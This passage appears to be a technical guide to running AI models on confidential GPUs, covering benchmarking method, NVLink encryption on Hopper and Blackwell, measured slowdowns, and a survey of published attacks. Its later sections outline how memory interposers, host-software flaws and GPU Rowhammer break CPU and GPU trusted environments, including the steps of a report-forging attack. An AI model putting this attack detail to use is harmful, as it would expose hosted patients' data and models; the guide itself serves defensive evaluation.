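1. Use the same host, GPU, disks, driver and serving software in both modes. Give the two virtual machines the same number of CPU cores and the same amount of memory.
2. Use an ordinary virtual machine as the baseline. A bare machine would add the cost of virtualisation to the result.
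3. Restart the system before each run.
4. Try the serving program with overlap on and off in each mode, and compare the best results.
5. Send real prompts, and raise the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops growing. Record the wait for the first token as well as the total speed.
6. Run each test at least five times, alternating between the modes. Asad and Grunseid's single runs varied by about two percentage points.
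7. Divide the difference by the ordinary speed.

The third step matters because earlier programs can leave a confidential GPU in a state where it seems fully busy but works slowly. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that lost only 2% after a restart.

Engineers should time whole requests with the CPU's clock because CUDA's event timer can return negative values in confidential mode. This fault also affects some libraries that time several versions of a GPU program at start-up and keep the fastest. They may keep a slow version, and the service then runs slowly without any error message. NVIDIA's fix makes the library read a clock on the GPU instead. Detailed profiling requires a debugging mode that adds delays, so it can show where time is spent but not how much confidential mode would slow a real service.

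A light load can also hide the loss. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 just over one request per second, throughput fell by only 1%, because the GPU had time to spare with confidential computing on or off. From such a test, the medical company can learn that its current users will notice little difference, but not how many more hospitals the server could take.

The size of the key-value cache can differ between the two runs even when nobody has changed the settings. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory, and serving programs usually set the cache size as a share of free memory, so the confidential run may have slightly less room for users' conversations. On a nearly full GPU, that could make the program move caches to the CPU. The engineers should therefore set the cache to the same fixed size in both runs.

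## Running one model across several GPUs

In confidential mode, a model that fits on one GPU should run on one GPU. The medical company's 70 GB of weights fit on a B200 with more than 100 GB to spare. But Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, so its weights take up 397 GB at 8 bits each, which is more than any single Hopper or Blackwell GPU can hold.

In an eight-GPU server, the NVLink connections run through NVSwitch chips, which can pass data from any GPU to any other. The most common way to split a model across the GPUs is tensor parallelism, where every GPU holds a slice of each layer. The GPUs add up their partial results in an all-reduce, usually twice per layer. These results are computed from users' prompts, and once they leave the GPU's package, the firewalls around its memory no longer protect them.

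### Encrypting with the copy engines

One solution is to encrypt transfers between GPUs as if they were transfers between a GPU and the CPU. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypts a block of data and puts the ciphertext in unprotected GPU memory. The ciphertext crosses NVLink, and the receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts it into protected memory. The switches handle only ciphertext, so the customer does not have to trust them with the data.

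NVIDIA says that this method adds delay and can slow some workloads. A program on the arithmetic units can normally read another GPU's memory in the middle of a calculation, but with this method it has to wait for copy engines at both ends.

During early access to the H100's confidential mode, a virtual machine could use several GPUs, but they worked independently without NVLink, according to a reply in the forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*. NVIDIA now supports two arrangements for an eight-GPU Hopper server. Either every GPU runs in the ordinary confidential mode, or all eight run in a mode called Protected PCIe and belong to one virtual machine. Of these two modes, only Protected PCIe allows a customer to split a model across GPUs over NVLink.

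### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Protected PCIe gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four switches. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs through bounce buffers, as on a single GPU, but sends data over NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Protected PCIe became generally available with driver version 570.

One customer has the whole server, so no other tenant shares the switches. The host still cannot read the GPUs' protected memory through PCIe. The main remaining risk is an attacker with physical access to the links.

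Someone who can read unencrypted traffic between the GPUs could see each layer's partial results during inference and the gradients, which are the corrections to the weights, during training. They could also read any weights or key-value caches that the software copied from one GPU to another. Unencrypted traffic also lacks the authentication tags that would reveal tampering.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this data but gives three reasons it would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The modification might also disturb the signals enough for the customer to notice errors or a slowdown. The reply calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

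These obstacles would stop a curious technician but may not stop an attacker with the right equipment and skill. A well-funded operator could work on a server for weeks before renting it out. The white paper does not mention NVLink when it promises protection against interposers, so Protected PCIe is unsuitable for a customer who needs that protection between GPUs.

Attestation has to cover the switches because they handle plaintext, so running the single-GPU verifier on each of eight GPUs is not enough. NVIDIA's multi-GPU verifier checks the reports from the GPUs and then those from the switches. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, it confirms that every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode, that the switches have the right configuration and valid measurements, and that the devices are connected as expected. It marks the GPUs as ready only after these checks pass.

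NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for driver 580 also lists some software limits. Programs must use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanges between GPUs. They cannot use CUDA interprocess communication, which lets separate programs share GPU memory and is used by some serving programs for faster all-reduces. In this mode, an operator also cannot give half the server to each of two customers.

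### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic as it passes, so data no longer needs to go through the copy engines. The switches carry ciphertext. A confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs.

NVLink support in confidential virtual machines arrived after the Blackwell chips did. In the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Someone replied that B200 support would come in a later release, and another post confirmed that it worked with driver 590. Engineers should check that the links are active before running a benchmark. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink on a B300 server, NCCL fell back to a network connection at about 10 MB/s. With NVLink on, two GPUs in a confidential virtual machine exchanged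 data at 510 GB/s.

On Blackwell, customers who share a server can each have several linked GPUs. On Yin and Wang's B300 server, a group could have one, two, four or eight GPUs and took 10 to 20 seconds to prepare. Two customers with two GPUs each could run at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs.

| | Copy-engine encryption | Protected PCIe | Blackwell NVLink encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
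| Data on NVLink | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Switches must be trusted with data | No | Yes | No |
| GPUs in one virtual machine | Not offered with NVLink on Hopper | Exactly eight | Up to eight |
| Main drawback | Extra copying | Exposure to physical attack | Some switch functions stop working |

When the server is shared, the operator still controls the switches. A host program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can communicate, and Yin and Wang point out that the customer's attestation covers neither this program nor the switches' routing tables. On Hopper, the same gap could expose plaintext. On Blackwell, misdirected traffic should remain unreadable as long as only the customer's attested GPUs have the keys, but the operator could still interrupt the traffic or see how much there is.

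### The speed of encrypted links

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four B200s with confidential computing on and off. The drops below come from their speeds:

| Test | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% |
| Reads by arithmetic units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
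| Writes by arithmetic units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
| All-to-all, where every GPU sends to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |

The first four rows are probably totals for all 12 sender–receiver pairs among the four GPUs. That would make the first figure 764 GB/s per pair, a plausible speed for this version of NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid's table lists a 10% drop for both all-reduce and all-to-all, which does not match the speeds beside it. They argue that NCCL hides part of the encryption delay by overlapping transfers, but a 16% drop in all-reduce speed gives little support for that. The 16% figure is the better one for estimating the effect on tensor parallelism.

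Confidential mode slows small messages more than large ones. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds in confidential mode, about four times the 3.7 microseconds it took in ordinary mode. Verma and Drean found a similar delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s. They also measured a delay of 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so encryption cannot be the main cause. They suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does extra work to start each exchange in confidential mode.

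### Why tensor parallelism is expensive

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs perform two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token. For a single user, each all-reduce combines only 16 KB at two bytes per number, so the amount of data hardly affects the time it takes. However, a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per all-reduce would add 1.6 to 2.4 ms per token.

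During prefill, each all-reduce covers many tokens. For a medical record of 8,000 tokens, each all-reduce is 131 MB, and the total is 21 GB. Transferring that takes 113 ms at 185 GB/s and 134 ms at 156 GB/s. The lower bandwidth therefore adds 21 ms, far more than the fixed delays.

Other ways to split a model need fewer exchanges or smaller ones:

- In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and serves different users. The copies need not communicate during inference.
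- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next GPU. Eight GPUs need only seven such transfers per token.
- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts. Each GPU holds some of the experts and receives only the tokens that need them.

Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode adds almost no overhead to pipeline, data and expert parallelism. But they did not test pipeline parallelism, and expert parallelism sends many small messages, which the fixed delay affects most. Large mixture-of-experts models often combine expert parallelism with data parallelism for attention, so each GPU handles attention for its own users and only the experts require communication between GPUs.

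### Results for MiniMax-M2.7

The most detailed multi-GPU test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid split it across eight B200s with tensor parallelism and ran it on a version of SGLang with NVIDIA's fixes. Each prompt had 1,024 tokens, and the server handled 32 requests at once. The last column shows the extra time for every 32 requests, calculated from the speeds.

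| Answer length | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Throughput lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 2,048 tokens, single run | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 0.3 s |
| 2,048 tokens, five runs | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% | 0.9 s |
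| 2,048 tokens, five more runs | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s | 2.8% | 0.7 s |

The 1.1% result is probably too low, because both sets of repeated runs gave about 3%. In the other runs, confidential mode added 0.7 to 1.0 seconds per 32 requests, regardless of answer length. The slowdown therefore seems to come from starting each request, which takes roughly 25 ms longer. Long answers spread this delay over more tokens. With 2,048-token answers, the same calculation gives 28 ms per request at 64 simultaneous requests and 19 ms at 128, so the estimate also holds reasonably well for busier servers.

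Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss to encrypted all-reduces during prefill, but their link measurements do not fully support this. A drop from 185 to 156 GB/s makes an all-reduce take 19% longer, which would add 0.8 seconds to the 256-token test only if all-reduces took up 4.3 of the 4.8 seconds that 32 requests take in ordinary mode. Other work at the start of a request, such as extra submissions and small copies, probably contributes as well.

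Confidential mode reduced speed on 2,048-token answers by 1.5% with four GPUs, about half the loss with eight. Four GPUs produced 2,420 tokens per second in confidential mode, and using all eight raised that by only 3 to 4%. A customer with eight GPUs would do better to run two copies of the model on four GPUs each. With 32 requests per copy, the two should produce about 4,840 tokens per second, while one eight-GPU copy with 64 requests reached 3,943.

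### Long prompts with and without tensor parallelism

Asad and Grunseid also varied the prompt length, with answers of 256 tokens and 32 requests at a time. They ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs for attention, and Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, with data parallelism for attention. Both used expert parallelism for the rest of the model. The table again includes the extra time per 32 requests.

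| Prompt length | MiniMax, with tensor parallelism | Qwen3.5, without |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% (0.7 s) | 11.1% (1.2 s) |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% (1.3 s) | 8.3% (1.1 s) |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% (1.5 s) | 2.2% (0.5 s) |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% (3.1 s) | 1.9% (0.8 s) |

With tensor parallelism, the extra time grew fourfold as prompts became eight times longer. Without it, the extra time showed no upward trend and became a smaller share of the total as requests took longer. This is consistent with attention all-reduces causing the growth.

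The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two tests used different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs, as well as different ways of splitting the model. Asad and Grunseid write that only the splitting differed. In another test, MiniMax on eight GPUs showed no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. At 3.1 seconds per 32 requests, it should have lost about 5%. Different scheduling settings in that test may explain the gap, but no experiment has separated the two effects.

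Confidential mode can slow unpatched software far more. Verma and Drean ran the Kimi K2.6 model with vLLM on B300s, using tensor parallelism across four or eight GPUs. With one request at a time, the model ran in confidential mode at 59% of its ordinary speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight. With 128 requests at a time, it ran at 73% and 68%. Splitting the model across more GPUs adds steps to each all-reduce and shortens the rest of the work, so delays take up a larger share of the time.

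Submissions also add to these losses. Verma and Drean found that the extra time per submission doubled on Blackwell when they went from one GPU to several. They found no similar increase on Hopper.

### Training

GPUs exchange more data during training than during inference because they also exchange gradients. An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured how much confidential computing slows training. Each GPU trained a copy of the model on different examples, and the GPUs encrypted and authenticated the gradients at every stage of the all-reduce. With four GPUs, each training step took 8 times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case.

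Blackwell's encryption circuits avoid most of this. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s:

| Model and method | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Extra time | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit (bf16), tensor parallelism | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit (FP8), tensor parallelism | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters, expert parallelism | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |

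The advice to train in 16-bit format is sound for this software, since the 8-bit format was slower even in ordinary mode. The mixture-of-experts result also shows that expert parallelism adds overhead in training.

Verma and Drean measured larger losses with different training software. Full training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight B300s lost 21% of its speed, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost 30%. On eight H200s, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 18% with full training and 32% with LoRA. LoRA does less computation per step, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

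Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire performance loss in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That explanation doesn't seem to apply generally, because the H200 GPUs exchanged plaintext over NVLink and still lost 18% or more. Submitting work to the GPUs and encrypting CPU memory probably also contribute. For planning, a loss of 10 to 15% is a reasonable assumption for well-tuned software on Blackwell, and 20 to 30% is safer for an unmodified standard training package.

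### The loss of multicast

NVSwitch chips support multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to several others. The switch can also add up numbers from several GPUs, which reduces the traffic needed for an all-reduce. Without these features, eight GPUs often perform an all-reduce by passing data around a ring. Each GPU sends one-eighth of the data in each of 14 steps, or 1.75 times the size of the data in total. When the switch does the additions, each GPU sends its data roughly once and its arithmetic units are free for other work.

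Verma and Drean explain that Hopper's Protected PCIe includes the switches in the trusted system, while Blackwell excludes them. A switch on Blackwell therefore cannot read the numbers it would need to add, so confidential mode turns multicast off. This improves security but takes away a useful optimisation. Some serving programs skipped an entire fast routine if any part of it required multicast, so they lost more than multicast itself. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang let one such routine use ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

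The most alarming figure for this loss is a 61% slowdown for Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang, reported in gentic.news' AI-generated article *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*. The figure came from a GitHub ticket by the cloud company Verda, which the research firm SemiAnalysis then publicised. The article omits the number of GPUs, the load and the exact baseline. It is also unclear whether throughput fell by 61%, which would leave 39% of the ordinary speed, or ordinary mode was 61% faster, which would leave 62%.

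The patched results for the same model show much smaller losses, although the article calls the slowdown permanent. Verda itself now advertises confidential computing on several B200s or B300s at up to 99% of full speed, a sales claim that nevertheless suggests the ticket described a software configuration customers can avoid. The 61% figure is best treated as a reason to check for multicast fallbacks.

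### NVIDIA's claim of 98%

In 2026, NVIDIA said that confidential mode could reach up to 98% of ordinary performance. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300s under Intel TDX, using SGLang with the fixes described above. NVIDIA does not state how many GPUs shared the model or how it split the work, but the weights alone need at least two B300s.

The results cover 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and answers of 1,024 tokens:

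| Prompt length | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Only two of the 14 tests reached 98%. The average was about 96%, which is still good and broadly agrees with Asad and Grunseid's result.

NVIDIA ran the tests without `--enable-symm-mem`, an SGLang option for faster exchanges between GPUs that can use multicast on ordinary servers. This makes the two modes easier to compare, but a customer moving from a fully tuned ordinary server could lose more performance. This choice may also explain part of the difference from Verda's 61%. NVIDIA lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the table, so the claim covers only throughput and steady token speed.

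A buyer running this model on patched software, with answers of about 1,000 tokens, can therefore expect to keep 92 to 99% of ordinary speed. The MiniMax results suggest a larger loss for short answers.

### Serving across several servers

Larger services also send data between servers, usually with GPUDirect RDMA, which confidential mode blocks. The data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. It passes through a bounce buffer at each end, and the virtual machines must also encrypt it for the network.

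This affects services that run prefill and decode on separate servers. Separating them keeps long prompts from delaying users who are already receiving answers, but the prefill server has to send each user's key-value cache to the decode server. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so an 8,000-token record produces 2.6 GB.

A 400-gigabit network card could move that in about 0.05 seconds by direct transfer. At 10 GB/s, each bounce-buffer crossing takes 0.26 seconds, or about half a second for both if the software does not overlap them. At the 3.5 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured in their slower test, the two crossings take 1.5 seconds. These are estimates, because Asad and Grunseid did not test separate prefill and decode servers.

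Until TDISP works for both network cards and GPUs, it is simpler to keep each user's prefill and decode on the same server. Tensor parallelism across servers is an especially poor choice because every layer would wait for the network and the bounce buffers.

### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next generation is meant to extend the protected group from a server to a whole rack. In January 2026, the company announced Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs with NVLink. NVIDIA said that confidential computing would cover the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them, and that partners would offer Rubin products in the second half of 2026.

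If this works as described, a model too large for eight GPUs could stay within one encrypted NVLink network and avoid the slow route between servers. Blackwell's confidential mode supports at most eight GPUs, and all the measurements above come from servers of that size or smaller. Encrypted NVLink became available on the B200 only after the GPU did, so a rack may also ship before its confidential mode works. A buyer should wait until NVIDIA's release notes list the full 72-GPU configuration, then ask for a test with confidential mode on and off.

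### Choosing a split for one model

Suppose the medical company replaces its model with Qwen3.5-397B and rents a server with eight B200s, each with 183 GB of usable memory. The company's prompts are 8,000 to 16,000 tokens long, and its summaries are about 256 tokens. The model's 397 GB of weights would fit on three GPUs, but a confidential group can contain only one, two, four or eight GPUs, so the smallest practical group is four.

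The company has three main options:

| Arrangement | Weights per GPU | Likely effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, tensor parallelism across eight GPUs | 50 GB | Largest loss on long prompts |
| Two copies, each with tensor parallelism across four GPUs | 99 GB | Smaller loss, but less room for users' caches |
| One copy, with data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism across eight GPUs | Slightly over 50 GB | 8.3% loss at 8,000 tokens and 2.2% at 16,000 |

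The third arrangement is the best starting point. It has the lowest measured loss at these prompt lengths, and Asad and Grunseid tested it with this exact model. In confidential mode, their server produced 625 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, or about 8,800 summaries an hour. With 16,000-token prompts, it produced about 5,100 summaries an hour.

Two copies may be better if the company cares more about the speed of a single summary when few people are using the service, because tensor parallelism splits the attention work for each record among four GPUs, while data parallelism leaves it all to one. Two copies can also run in separate virtual machines, so one can keep serving while the other restarts.

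The same model would fit in the 640 GB of an eight-GPU H100 server, but the NVLink traffic between the GPUs would be unencrypted. A cheaper Hopper server could be acceptable if the company trusts the data centre's physical security, but if it is worried about hardware tampering, it should choose Blackwell even if Hopper is faster for the price.

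## Testing the protection against known attacks

Hardware tampering threatens the CPU as well as the GPU. The confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU, the prompts and answers in plaintext, and the session keys for the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine therefore does not need to break into the GPU. Most of the published attacks relevant to a confidential GPU work this way. Some require a few minutes of unsupervised physical access to the server, while others require only control of its software.

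### Two weaknesses of encrypted memory

Main memory is harder to protect than PCIe traffic because it carries hundreds of gigabytes per second. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, CPU makers therefore chose a form of AES whose output depends only on the key, the data and the physical address, with no tag to detect replayed data.

This encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If an address can hold only "yes" or "no", an attacker who has learnt which ciphertext stands for which can read the value without the decryption key. A patient's record varies too much for an attacker to match its possible values to ciphertexts in this way, but a cryptographic key stored in memory can be vulnerable.

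Intel's attestation reports use ECDSA, a standard signature scheme. For each signature, the signer picks a secret random number *k* and derives a public number *r* from it. The signer then computes:

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*

Here *h* is the hash of the message and *d* is the private key. The processor works through *k* in small pieces that each have few possible values, so an attacker with a dictionary can work them out from the ciphertext. Anyone who knows *k* can then find the private key:

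*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

For example, let *d* = 5, *k* = 3, *h* = 4 and *r* = 7. The signer computes (4 + 35) ÷ 3 = 13. The attacker computes (13 × 3 − 4) ÷ 7 = 5, which is the private key. Real ECDSA uses modular arithmetic and much larger numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The other weakness is missing freshness. The processor cannot tell whether encrypted data is the latest version, so old ciphertext decrypts normally.

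### Four memory interposers

Researchers disclosed four attacks in 2025 and 2026 that put an interposer between the processor and a memory module. All four also require the attacker to control the host's software, which the operator already does.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Reads and writes SGX memory, and falsifies attestation on SEV-SNP |
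| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Extracts the key that signs SGX reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records ciphertext | Extracts keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Drops writes | Reads TDX memory and forges TDX reports |

The figures for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The post also says that WireTap took less than 45 minutes. DDRop's figure covers only parts, not labour or development.

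DDR5 matters most for confidential GPUs because current servers use it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. The TEE.fail researchers attacked AMD Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on. The feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer gets the ciphertext from the bus instead.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes and requires a compromised operating system kernel. The kernel requirement would stop an intruder who only has physical access to the data centre, but not the operator's own staff.

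### Passing GPU attestation without a protected GPU

TEE.fail also used the stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential computing. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". The researchers stole the signing key from the CPU, so the GPU's own key and firewalls stayed intact.

The attack works because the CPU's signature links the two attestation reports. An operator with a stolen CPU key can sign a report that lists the approved software and contains the hash of a genuine GPU's report. The medical company's model could then run on a GPU whose protections are off, even though both reports pass every check.

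A stolen key also works away from the server it came from. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a cloud machine. If the company's policy accepts any up-to-date processor, the attacker can get the model key without entering the operator's data centre. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

The CPU makers' certificates identify individual chips, so the company can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that the operator has registered. The WireTap researchers gave similar advice to blockchain networks after using a forged report to join one project's test network. Registration blocks outsiders who use unregistered chips, but it does not stop an employee with physical access to a registered server.

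### DDRop and forged TDX reports

DDRop interferes with the memory bus, which WireTap and TEE.fail only monitor. De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer that causes an error on the memory module's command bus and blocks the wire that would report it. The module discards the write, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. Someone has to install the interposer once, which takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

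On TDX, it proceeds as follows:

1. The host asks Intel's TDX module to add a page to the tables that control which memory a virtual machine can use. This is a routine request.
2. The module writes empty entries to the page. The interposer drops those writes, so the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared.
3. The old ciphertext decrypts into entries that let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address in the server.

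The attacker can now corrupt the settings of another customer's virtual machine. They don't have that machine's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on the machine's debug flag. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97%. The host can then copy the machine's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, and the machine's attestation status never changes.

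This attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's machine, but it does not stop the second attack, in which the attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrites its launch measurement with that of the approved software. The TDX module then signs a valid report that identifies the backdoored machine as running the approved software.

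The forged report is the more serious result for the medical company, because its key broker would release the model key. The company should still ask for cryptographic integrity, which protects the hospitals' data in a virtual machine that is already running.

DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). However, the researchers report the debug and forgery attacks only for TDX.

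### NVIDIA's goal and the CPU makers' position

In response to TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it, but customers should not count on a fix unless the companies change their position.

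NVIDIA's 2025 white paper nevertheless lists resistance to interposers on both PCIe and DDR among its goals. NVIDIA can encrypt PCIe traffic because it makes the GPU and its driver, but it cannot do the same for DDR because the CPU controls and encrypts that memory.

The goal is credible for PCIe, because new initialisation vectors prevent the dictionary attack, counters detect dropped messages, and none of the four interposer attacks targeted PCIe. It is not credible for DDR, because two of those attacks worked on current processors with equipment costing no more than $1,000. NVIDIA's 2026 guide, which excludes physical attacks altogether, is more accurate than the white paper, so buyers should follow the guide.

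### Attacks from the host's software

A cloud administrator may control the hypervisor without touching the server. AMD and Intel both promise protection against this attacker, so a successful attack is a flaw they would be expected to fix.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), a project page for a paper at the ACM CCS conference, describes a recent attack on AMD processors. When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records the owner of each page of memory. The attacker changes the routing on Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor, so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's checks pass, but the real table remains uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report.

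Mior is one of four attacks that XCA lists against SEV-SNP. All four are possible because AMD lets the motherboard's firmware program much of the routing, although SEV-SNP does not trust that firmware. Intel supplies signed code for the equivalent task. This suggests that AMD needs to change the design as well as issue a patch for each attack.

*SKYFALL*, a paper for a 2027 security conference, describes an attack that exploits a cache on AMD processors. To save time, the processor guesses where a value is in the cache from a short hash of its address, but two addresses can have the same hash. An attacker who controls the host picks an address that collides with one the confidential virtual machine has used. The processor then briefly works with the wrong data, leaving traces from which the attacker can recover that data. AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671. According to The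 Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both attacks expose data, but only Mior also changes memory and forges reports.

Intel's record is better in some respects. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke showed that an attacker could forge SEV-SNP reports by making two addresses refer to the same memory. Intel's processors check for this when they start. Wilke also examined single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction and watches what changes. SEV-SNP was vulnerable to this. TDX has a built-in defence, but Wilke found a flaw in how it detects the attack.

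TDX still needs regular patches. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November 2026, when Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities. Some fixes were not yet available.

On this evidence, TDX has the stronger record against a hostile administrator, but neither processor is safe from a technician with an interposer. The difference in the number of published attacks may partly reflect where researchers have looked, so it is a weak reason to replace up-to-date AMD servers.

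### How a CPU patch reaches the attestation report

A customer cannot update the firmware on the operator's CPU, but can refuse to use a machine that lacks the required version. CPU makers give each security-relevant component a version number, and the processor includes these numbers in its attestation report. Intel also publishes a list showing which combinations of version numbers are up to date. If the medical company's policy requires version 12 of a component and a server reports version 11, the broker withholds the model key.

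AMD also guards against a machine that reports a false firmware version. The processor derives its signing key from the firmware versions and a secret in the chip, so old firmware cannot produce a signature that matches the certificate for newer firmware.

The company has to update its policy after each relevant fix, because a report from old firmware can still carry a valid signature. Between the day an attack becomes public and the day the operator has patched its servers, a strict policy would stop the service, while a lenient one would accept a known flaw. The company should decide in advance which it prefers.

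This system works against flaws such as SKYFALL once AMD has issued a fix and the policy requires it. It does not help against TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines.

### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Researchers have documented fewer attacks on the GPU itself. The most active line of research is on Rowhammer, an attack that rapidly reads one row of memory cells to flip bits in the neighbouring rows.

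*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. It produced up to eight bit flips across four memory banks of an RTX A6000 and used such flips to make a neural network less accurate. *GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which let an ordinary program on the GPU take control of the GPU's memory and then the computer's CPU.

NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can correct memory errors. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated ECC on the A6000. Earlier attacks used many of their reads on decoy rows, to divert the memory's built-in defence from the target. GPUThor reads the rows next to its target several times as often as the decoys. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 to 758 for earlier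 attacks on the A6000.

The A6000's ECC uses one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the GPU flips a correct bit and reports no problem. Over several days with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly.

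A detected error shuts down every program on the GPU, so an attacker could crash the GPU about once an hour. But programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, and the researchers used that time to gain full control of a host whose IOMMU was off. The silent error let them take control even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

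Lin and colleagues tested the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that did not let customers turn on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result by saying the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled.

### Whether Rowhammer reaches a confidential GPU

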